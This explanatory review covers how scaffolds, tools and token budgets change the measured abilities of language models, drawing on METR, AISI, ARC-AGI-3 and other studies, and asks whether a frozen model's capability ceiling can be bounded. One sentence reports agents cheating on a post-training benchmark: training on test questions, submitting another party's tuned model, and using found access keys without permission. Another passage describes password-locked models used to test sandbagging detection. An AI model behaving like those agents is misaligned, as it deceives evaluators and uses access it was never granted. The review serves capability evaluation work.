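The two rows for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, differ only in the scaffold. An agent in an ordinary scaffold tends to stay with the first training method it tries, and it often changes several things at once, so it can't tell which one helped. TrainExplorer gives the agent a library of more than 300 research papers to choose methods from and makes it change one component at a time. In a test on one of the base models, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning stage that draws on the library and 34.2% without the one-change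 rule. Through the library, a newly published method can become an option the next time an agent retrains an old model.

Agents still fall well short of the developers' own versions on average, but they sometimes win on a single skill. In the March results, an agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software tools correctly, while Google's version scored 67%. Google used far more computation but was building a general assistant, whereas the agent had only one test to improve on. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model may also need only one skill, so the average understates what agents can do for that purpose. However, the benchmark uses very small models and skills that have plenty of public training data and can be scored automatically, so its results don't show that an agent could do the same for a large model, or for a skill whose training data is hard to get.

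Rank and colleagues caught some agents cheating by training on test questions, submitting a model someone else had already tuned, and using access keys they had found to generate data without permission.

Weaker models can learn post-training skills from stronger ones. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 281 practice tasks, most of them from published research, and had leading models work through them in a scaffold that included warnings about common mistakes. They then fine-tuned an existing open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 324 successful sessions. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, about level with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 in the same set-up. The model took the test without the extra warnings, so its weights now held part of what the scaffold had supplied. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with no such training, scored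 36.4% in the same comparison.

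## How large the measured gains are

Researchers measure the effect of scaffold changes by testing the same model with different scaffolds. Some found no gain, while others saw scores roughly triple. Much of this variation arises because replacing a poor scaffold helps far more than replacing a good one. Results also depend on the kind of task and on whether the researchers measured tasks solved or money spent.

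### An early test with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR tried to estimate how much later enhancements could add to a model's measured abilities. It collected 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers, science questions and rough numerical estimates. It then ran a series of agents on them, most built on versions of GPT-4.

METR first compared successive versions of the model in a simple scaffold that offered only a command line and Python. The base model completed 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, after OpenAI's post-training, completed 30%. That jump was about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR then kept the June 2023 model and added tools to the scaffold for browsing, editing files and reading images. In the final version, the agent proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on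 8,947 human ratings, picked one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of six points and the gain was not statistically significant. Two well-known outside scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did worse than METR's simplest one.

Only the last eight points were gained with the model's weights fixed, since OpenAI's post-training changed them. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though METR still expected "substantial headroom".

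METR gave reasons its figures could be too high. It chose tasks near the agents' level, where differences between agents show up most, and it kept some task families only after an agent had solved part of them. It also spent just a day or two on prompts for the base model, so some of the apparent effect of post-training may have come from poor prompting of the base model.

The figures could also be too low. Few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities, and METR thought these might be less similar to what OpenAI had already trained the model to do, so more easy gains would remain. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, and it left many obvious techniques untried.

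### Good scaffolds compared with each other

By 2026, companies had put far more work into scaffolds, and some readers suspected that METR was underrating models by testing them in its own scaffolds. In February, METR checked this by comparing models' *time horizons* in its scaffolds with those in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

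METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. METR then randomly resampled its results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, barely changed the result.

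One explanation is that people use these products interactively and correct the agent as it works, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, though no user was there to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. METR's versions of both products were also a little rough, and METR thought small changes might improve them moderately.

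A larger comparison, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much the same. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Because an agent's results vary between runs, they also reran many combinations with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as a simple rerun, while changing the model altered 26%. On 445 other tasks, the data ruled out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

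Most earlier studies ran each combination only once or twice, which makes their results hard to interpret. Ten runs of the same agent can differ by as much as six points. With 45 tasks, even a true difference of 13 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

Some of the differences were real but specific to particular pairs of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by eight to nine points. When the model's answer hit the maximum length, Claude Code prompted it to continue and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended at that limit, and 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than two on the larger set.

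Zhao and colleagues report much wider gaps on the same benchmark. In their comparison of six scaffolds, cited in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), the best and worst differed by up to 44 points for one model. They tested lightweight models, which may depend more on the scaffold.

Testing the argument's second premise requires evidence that follows a scaffold over time. Only two of these results do that, and neither supports the premise. Ben Sghaier and colleagues, whom Liu and Han cite, ran 35 successive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model and found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled. Liu and Han put Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and it came within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks, although so small a set could hide a real difference. Both tests used general coding products that were already good. Yang and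 colleagues, by contrast, more than doubled a small model's average score by replacing a generic scaffold with ones tailored to single jobs.

### Scaffolds that leave something out

The largest recent gains come from repairing a scaffold that withheld information from the model. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, has a standard scaffold that gives every company's model the same minimal interface. OpenAI examined this scaffold after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly, and reported its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After each move, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every move.

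OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other replaces a long history with a summary. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, now reports results for both kinds of scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives these scores for one model on games that are not public:

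| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best run in the adapted scaffold cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run in the standard one. Even at maximum effort, where the gap was smallest, the model scored about 36 points higher in the adapted scaffold.

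Comparisons between models are misleading if they mix scores from the two columns. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026) warns about a widely shared comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, in which 7.8% is GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the standard scaffold. ARC Prize keeps the standard scaffold to treat all companies alike, and because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself which notes to keep.

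Each row of the table holds the weights constant, so the gap between the columns is due to the scaffold. The gap suggests how much a tester can miss by choosing an unsuitable scaffold. It is poor evidence that a released model will keep improving, because OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and already offered that setting to its customers.

A faulty connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can have just as large an effect. In a study by Zheng and colleagues that Liu and Han discuss, five scaffolds differed by 27.4 points with the same model. One of them scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

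### The same result for less money

A scaffold can also change the cost of a result. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of the accuracy and cost of AI agents. Their data covered 18 models and eight benchmarks, most of which had results for both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for that benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, some switches to a specialised scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so the largest savings were equivalent to about two years of falling prices.

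The hundredfold figure comes from curves that show the best accuracy each scaffold reached at each price. Different points on a curve can come from different models, so the figure is weaker evidence about any single model. Individual models had mixed results when moved from one scaffold to another. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made every model cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, a specialised research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. It also changed the ranking so much that any two models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order.

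To compare the influence of scaffolds with that of models, Gundlach and colleagues began with the equation

logit(accuracy) = *a* + *b* × log(price) + benchmark effect

The logit of an accuracy *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). It stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts nearly five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. The benchmark effect accounts for some tests being harder than others. This equation explained about 52% of the variation in scores, after an adjustment for the number of variables. Adding a term for each model improved the fit, but adding a term for each scaffold instead improved it more, so scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did.

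That finding needs several qualifications, some of them stated in the paper. The baseline for most scaffolds was one general-purpose scaffold in which the model acts by writing Python code, and a weaker baseline would have made every alternative look better. The specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to work elsewhere. The data also don't show how scaffolds have improved over time.

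The method favours scaffolds because most of them ran on a single benchmark, so a scaffold's term has to fit only that benchmark's results, while a model's term has to fit results from every benchmark the model took. All 18 models were also leading ones when they came out, and a wider range would probably have given models a larger share. Sun and colleagues, whom Liu and Han cite, got the opposite result by holding one factor constant at a time. Scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the same scaffold.

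Cost differences between scaffolds also depend on the model. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the number of tasks solved. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. Like cheaper inference, these savings can pay for more attempts, which helps when the user can recognise a success.

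### Larger budgets and different kinds of task

Whoever runs an agent chooses its tools and also limits how much computation it may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this limit at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Six models ran in one simple scaffold, which summarised the history when it grew too long and let the model submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the models' average gain when the compute budget rose above each benchmark's usual level.

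| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
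| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks may understate the effect of a larger budget, because their usual budgets were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that performance on the same two benchmarks improved by about 25% when the budget rose from one million tokens to ten million. On HealthBench, however, multiplying the budget by more than 600 made almost no difference.

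AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak. Results on Humanity's Last Exam are consistent with this. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the scaffold included feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Users usually have no answer key, so the lower figure is more realistic for such questions.

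AISI measured some of its largest gains on hacking tasks, which give the model feedback as it works. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so further gains become steadily more expensive. AISI could not say exactly how much of the effect came from the scaffold and how much from the model, but newer models made better use of the extra tokens in the same type of scaffold.

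AISI later translated such results into time horizons, using a stricter standard of 80% success. For the leading models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. In May 2026 AISI acknowledged that testing with its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens and its simple scaffold underestimates what models can do.

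These gains need no new invention and no change to the weights or the scaffold. Performance improves when someone spends more on tokens or when the price of a token falls.

### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

Scaffolds make up for things a model does badly, such as planning, remembering and checking its work. If each generation of models does these things better on its own, scaffolds will add less and less, and a model released next year will improve less after release than GPT-4 did.

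Results on software repair support this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists GPT-4o scores from 23.2% to 38.8%, depending on the scaffold. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a far more elaborate one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a similar narrowing on SWE-bench. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal scaffold, but that gap has since begun to close. AISI cautions that the benchmark may have become too easy, or that scaffold builders may need time to catch up with new models.

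*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the question most directly. Public results on SWE-bench Verified show that OpenHands, an elaborate scaffold, beat the minimal mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 5.5 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Part of the decline is because the stronger model has fewer failures left to fix, but OpenHands also eliminated a smaller share of those failures, 16% compared with 29% for the older model.

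Hu and colleagues ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. On 300 repair tasks, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the early DeepSeek-R1 gained little from OpenCode, mid-strength models gained more, and the strongest gained almost nothing. Apparently, a model has to be good enough to use a complex scaffold before it can benefit from one. This would also explain why Yang and colleagues' weakest small model gained least from its tailored scaffolds.

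The objection fails on larger and less familiar tasks. Hu and colleagues also used ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a whole program after experimenting with a finished copy. Only the strongest models benefited consistently from OpenCode on this benchmark. On the full set of 200 programs, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in the minimal scaffold and 52.3 in Claude Code, and the same change raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45.1 to 52.8.

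Hu and colleagues then added components to the minimal scaffold one at a time. Sub-agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised the two models' scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. General-purpose sub-agents lowered the scores. Automatic shortening of the history also lowered them; it cut the tokens in the prompts by more than half but lost details the models needed later.

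The logs suggest that the full set of components helped by improving how the model experimented on the original program. In one task, the model in the minimal scaffold ran 133 experiments without covering the program's main functions, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. In the fuller scaffold, it ran 43 experiments and its copy passed 68%. In another task, the model in the minimal scaffold ran only three experiments before it began to write code, and its copy passed 62% of the tests. The fuller scaffold led it to run 45, and its copy passed 75%.

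Hu and colleagues suggest that software repair tasks suit strong models because the procedure is fairly fixed and the changes are small. Developers may also have trained their models heavily on such tasks, so that the models have learned to do what the scaffold used to do for them. Since most studies of scaffolds use software repair, published results probably understate how much scaffolds help strong models on other work.

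Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found the same split on questions for AI assistants. Starace compared three scaffolds across five models and preregistered the prediction that weaker models would gain more. This held on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Claude Opus, the most capable of the five, gained the most.

Gundlach and colleagues consider that future models might build whatever tools they need, making elaborate scaffolds unnecessary. They think scaffolds are more likely to remain as important as they are now or become more important, but they offer this as a personal view, and their data can't be used to test it.

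In AISI's hacking tests, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. One recent model's time horizon grew from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A test with a low token limit therefore misses more of what a new model can do than it did with models from a year or two earlier.

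## Whether a fixed model has a ceiling

A better scaffold can raise a model's score by making it succeed more often at tasks it already solves now and then, or by getting it to solve tasks it has never solved. Kim and colleagues call more frequent success *elicitation* and success on new tasks *expansion*. (Most writers use "elicitation" more broadly, for any work that brings out a model's best performance.)

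If later scaffolds only help a model succeed more often at tasks it can already sometimes solve, testers can find its eventual limit before release by running each task many times and noting which ones it ever solves. But if later scaffolds also let the model solve new tasks, no number of runs with today's scaffold will show how far it can go.

### Counting tasks solved at least once

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in *k* attempts. A tester runs each task *n* times, counts the successes *c*, and averages this estimate over all the tasks:

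pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only failures. If a system succeeds once in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain no success, so pass@2 is 50%.

Suppose scaffold A solves five of ten tasks every time and never solves the other five. Scaffold B can solve eight of the ten, but succeeds at each only a quarter of the time.

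| Attempts per task | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% |

An ordinary benchmark reports only the first row, where A looks much better, although B can solve more of the tasks.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Nobody can run unlimited attempts, and a model that chooses its words partly at random would eventually produce almost any short answer. Solving a high share of problems at least once is therefore informative only where a lucky guess is unlikely. For example, one of Kim and colleagues' tests asks for a diagnosis from a list of 22. Random guessing would find the right one within 64 attempts about 95% of the time, which is roughly what their systems scored.

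### Higher reliability on the same tasks

LawBench is a better test because the model has to name the full set of criminal charges in a legal case. Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness, the automated search for scaffolds, to improve the results of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B without changing its weights. The original scaffold put solved examples in the prompt, while the optimised one prepared notes from the same examples and retrieved the relevant ones for each case. For comparison, they tested GPT-OSS-120B, which has about six times as many weights.

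| Model | Scaffold | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Optimised | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Original | 28.0% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Optimised | 38.7% | 59% |

With one attempt, the small model in its optimised scaffold beat the large model in the original scaffold by 16 points. The large model overtook it at 11 attempts and led by 4 points at 64 attempts.

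Most of the small model's gain came from elicitation. With the original scaffold, it solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. With the optimised scaffold, it solved 49 of those 53 and seven others at least once. The 49 cases account for 21 of the 25 points it gained in its single-attempt score.

The large model's final lead is only four cases, which is weak evidence that a larger model can solve more. A more informative result is that optimising the large model's own scaffold raised its success rate at one attempt by almost 11 percentage points, while the number of cases it solved at least once fell by one. In a chemistry test where the model has to name the starting materials of a reaction, the small model failed 68 of 100 problems in all 64 attempts, even with the optimised scaffold.

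### Tasks that require interaction

A scaffold has more influence when the model must act, see the result and act again, because the scaffold then affects what the model sees next. On the question about the producer of *Blow Out*, for example, the model never found the passage it needed in 128 attempts with the original scaffold, but almost always answered correctly once a revised scaffold improved the second search.

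The model could answer the question without any change to its weights. A tester who ran the original system 128 times would have mistaken a limit of the scaffold for a limit of the model.

Zhai and colleagues explain why repetition can't make up for this kind of fault. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to find out who the director is before it can write a search for that person's nationality. If the scaffold allows only one search, a thousand attempts will all stop at the same point. Zhai and colleagues therefore measure coverage against two budgets, the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction in each.

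Zhai and colleagues used this measure to test whether reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, expands what an agent can do. On 100 questions that needed two dependent searches, a small Qwen model solved 77 at least once before training and 81 after it, with five newly solved and one no longer solved. On 100 mathematics problems without tools, three were newly solved and three no longer solved. Zhai and colleagues call the result on dependent searches a substantial expansion. However, the mathematics result suggests that a few questions can switch between solved and unsolved by chance, so a net gain of four is modest evidence.

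### Hard tasks and stronger systems

Kim and colleagues ran similar comparisons on two interactive benchmarks. HotpotQA, the source of the *Blow Out* question, requires a model to combine facts from several passages. AppWorld requires an agent to write code that operates simulated apps. Across all tasks, the optimised scaffolds often brought the weaker system close to a stronger one or ahead of it. But on the hard tasks, none of the selected scaffolds beat the stronger system at any number of attempts.

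| Hard tasks, pass@128 | Original scaffold | Selected optimised scaffolds | Stronger system, original scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.7% (Qwen3-8B) | 70.7% to 73.2% | 78.0% (Qwen3-32B) |
| AppWorld | 82.5% (GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort) | 88.9% to 92.1% | 92.1% (GPT-OSS-120B, high effort) |

The HotpotQA result looks more like a ceiling. All 40 scaffolds from one search stayed below the larger model on hard questions. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more hard questions in the practice set. Single-attempt success rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model, but coverage at 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%. In a separate test on all the questions, they raised the limit on searches per attempt from two to twelve and the limit on model calls from four to twelve, but average coverage did not improve.

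However, judging by the percentages, the hard set contained only 41 questions, so the gap between the best optimised scaffold and the larger model was two questions. Kim and colleagues also chose scaffolds by their average success, which favours reliability. In one search, the scaffold with the best pass@1 did not have the best pass@128. They suggest that future searches reward success on tasks that no earlier scaffold has solved.

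The AppWorld result is weaker evidence for a ceiling. The optimised scaffolds expanded what the model could do, solving hard tasks that the original scaffold never solved. The stronger system also had the same weights and reasoned for longer, so a limit in the weights can't explain its lead. Kim and colleagues did not report testing the optimised scaffolds at high effort, and the combination might do better than either change alone.

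A scaffold that helps a model solve more tasks of one kind can make it solve fewer of another. When Kim and colleagues moved the scaffold they had optimised on LawBench and two other classification tasks to three new datasets, coverage at 64 attempts fell 6 to 11 points below that of the original scaffold. On one of the new datasets, a set of banking queries with one correct label each, the scaffold used a prompt that allowed several labels, which had suited legal cases with several charges. Because no single scaffold is best on every task, a tester estimating what a model can do has to count the tasks it solves with any of many scaffolds.

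### When the weights are the obstacle

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a failed scaffold search. After sixty rounds of search, Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, averaged 0.42% on AIME competition problems, or about two correct answers in 480 attempts. Training the model's weights further, with the original scaffold, raised the score to 15.42%.

At the start, 96% of the model's answers hit the length limit unfinished. The search tested capping each response, limiting the number of turns and adding a step to recover a final answer, but none of these changed the model's habit of writing too much. Training the model on its own correct answers did, because those answers were short enough to fit within the limit.

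A little training then made the scaffold search useful. After a short first round of training, a search raised the share of attempts with a readable final answer from 0.8% to 4.4%. Searching without training had gained only 0.6 points, even with ten times as many attempts. Alternating short rounds of training and search eventually brought the score on the problems to 28.3%.

By contrast, on questions that the model answered by searching Wikipedia, scaffold search alone matched the best result from training with only 6% as many attempts. This was largely because the scaffold could control which documents came back.

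The mathematics result shows how a model can have a lower ceiling when its weights are frozen than when someone can train them. But the limit also depended on the experiment's cap of 8,192 tokens per response. With a higher cap, the untrained model might have finished more of its answers.

### Whether anyone can set an upper bound

These searches lasted a few dozen rounds and mostly used small models. Nobody has spent years trying to get the most out of one leading model, and some people in AI safety argue that this makes it impossible to put an upper bound on what today's models can do. For example, no experiment has ruled out that today's best models could automate 95% of current AI research tasks, given a strong team, four years, and a tenth of the computation used in pre-training. Many experts would reject that claim.

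One reason is that companies replace their models quickly. A base model lasts a little under a year and a leading post-trained version only a few months, so researchers gain more by moving to the next model than by continuing to work on the old one. Developers also shifted their focus from chatbots in 2023 and 2024 to coding agents in 2025 and 2026. The last models that researchers explored thoroughly may be the BERT family of language models (2018) and, before that, the image-recognition network ResNet-50 (2015). Thousands of people spent years finding uses for them.

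A thorough search would also need methods that don't exist yet. For example, a tester in early 2024 could not have predicted the effect of reasoning training from the techniques then in public use. This argument includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the ways to bring out a model's abilities, so it applies most directly to weights that someone can train. There are fewer ways to improve a model whose weights are frozen.

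In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) argues that no known law limits language models in general in the way that physical laws prevent a tower or hot-air balloon from reaching the moon. He once expected that models trained to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and he was wrong.

Some apparent limits can be overcome without new weights. For example, writing out intermediate steps lets a network reason more steps ahead than its fixed amount of computation per token would seem to allow. But newly trained models overcame most of the limits Carlini lists, so those cases are weak evidence of how far an older model can go. Carlini expects some obstacle to appear eventually, though he doesn't know what it will be.

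One reply to the no-upper-bound argument is that researchers could estimate the limits fairly well by extrapolating trends and trying hard to improve a model. This would not be easy, and the answer would depend on what counts as automating a task, but some indirect evidence already exists.

METR used this approach in November 2025 to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon on software tasks at 2 hours 42 minutes. It then used the range of past growth rates to project a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. METR also looked for signs that it had underestimated the model. Two other scaffolds seemed to do worse than its own, and allowing more than five million tokens per attempt helped little. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, well within the original margin of error.

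A forecast for a company's next models should also cover its existing ones, because a method that greatly improved an old model would probably help its successors too. But METR looked only six months ahead, while published weights can stay in use for years. It also warned that a breakthrough in algorithms could break the trend. In its evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview, METR reported that it could not confidently set a bound.

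The lack of a proven limit makes a failed test weaker evidence than a successful one, but it does not make the 95% claim likely. A success proves that a model can do a task, while a failure shows only that it did not do so with the methods and budget the tester tried.

### Sorting failures by how easy they are to fix

Evaluators can't wait four years to see what other people get a model to do, so METR recommends that they look at why each attempt failed and estimate which failures later work would remove. Its guidelines sort failures into three kinds.

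| Kind of failure | Meaning | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix works on nearly every task | The model wrongly states that it can't use the internet | Repair it and continue, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on practice tasks |
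| Trade-off | An easy fix for one task may cause trouble on another | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either repair it, or try to fix the pattern on practice tasks and count what remains as failures |

METR lists three signs that a failure due to the model's habits is spurious. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject can spot and correct the failure, GPT-4 can be trained to identify it with high accuracy, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. A standing instruction can correct a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but if the model misjudges them in both directions, the same instruction will help on some tasks and hurt on others.

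In 2024, METR applied this method to 152 failed attempts by GPT-4o in a simple scaffold. It classed 78 failures as spurious, 68 as real and six as trade-offs. To check whether the spurious failures were fixable, it chose ten attempts in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Evaluators rewound each attempt to that point, sampled new actions until one avoided the mistake, and let the agent continue.

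Four of the ten attempts then succeeded. In three of the other six, the agent repeated the same action until it ran out of tokens. Removing one fault can expose another, so fixing all 78 spurious failures might not produce 78 successes. A scaffold could probably include this repair, since an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, recognised the unsupported step in all 20 cases METR showed it.

Sorting failures involves judgement, and METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that misclassifying them can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. "Real" failures are those that METR doesn't expect moderate work to fix. They aren't necessarily permanent limits, since a more sophisticated scaffold that takes a lot of work to build might fix some of them. One of METR's examples from 2024 is the difficulty of compressing the state of a long task into the space a model can read. By 2026, saved notes and automatic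 summaries had eased this problem considerably, though the models using them were newer and may have been better at it.

### Evidence that would reveal a ceiling

A frozen model would have reached a ceiling if further work on prompts, tools and scaffolds did not let it solve any more tasks within a given budget. It could still become more useful, or more dangerous, by solving the same tasks more reliably. For example, a better scaffold might let it succeed half the time on a task it now solves once in 64 attempts. This would matter a great deal to someone who has only one chance, but little to someone who can retry many times and recognise a success.

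Good evidence for a ceiling would be a set of hard tasks that several teams tried with different methods and none of their scaffolds solved, even after hundreds of attempts and with larger budgets. The weights would then be the likely obstacle. The case would be stronger if a small amount of further training made those tasks solvable, as in the *WHALE* experiment.

The teams would also have to show that they are good at finding hidden abilities. METR suggests trying an evaluation procedure on a model trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Evaluators who don't know the password should still be able to recover the abilities it unlocks. If they can't, their failure to find an ability in an ordinary model is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

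Researchers could use older models to test for a ceiling without having to forecast. They could take a leading model from 18 months ago, give it the best scaffolds and budgets now available, and compare it with current models on the same tasks. If the old model nearly caught up, its release tests had missed much of what it could do. If it stayed far behind after a serious effort, most of the progress since then must have come from new weights. Researchers have little incentive to make that effort, because by then they can use a better model.

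## What five years of progress could add up to

Without a test of that kind, any estimate of how much five years of work could improve one model has to start from gains that researchers measured one technique at a time. Those gains can't be added together directly, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into the extra training computation that would have had the same effect.

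### Compute-equivalent gain

They call the result the *compute-equivalent gain*, or CEG, and define it in four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of computation *C* and measure its performance, *p*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its performance with the enhancement, *p*\*.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training computation that a model would need to reach *p*\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide one by the other: CEG = *C*′ / *C*

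If a model with a new tool does as well as one trained with five times the computation, the tool's gain is 5. The comparison assumes that developers spent the computation efficiently in both cases.

The third step is the difficult one because it requires a series of models of different sizes. Instead of running experiments, Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the larger model's training computation to the smaller one's is a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement.

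Toolformer, from 2023, shows how this works. It is a language model with 6.7 billion weights, which its developers trained further to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering program. Researchers count training computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, and OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so on those tests

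CEG > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

The extra training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.1% of the original amount.

On general question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with about seven times as much computation, so the gain was at least a factor of about 7. In translation it showed no significant improvement, even though it had a translation tool, so the gain there was a factor of 1. The comparison with GPT-3 is also flawed because the two models come from different families, and some of the difference between them may have nothing to do with tools.

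### What the survey found

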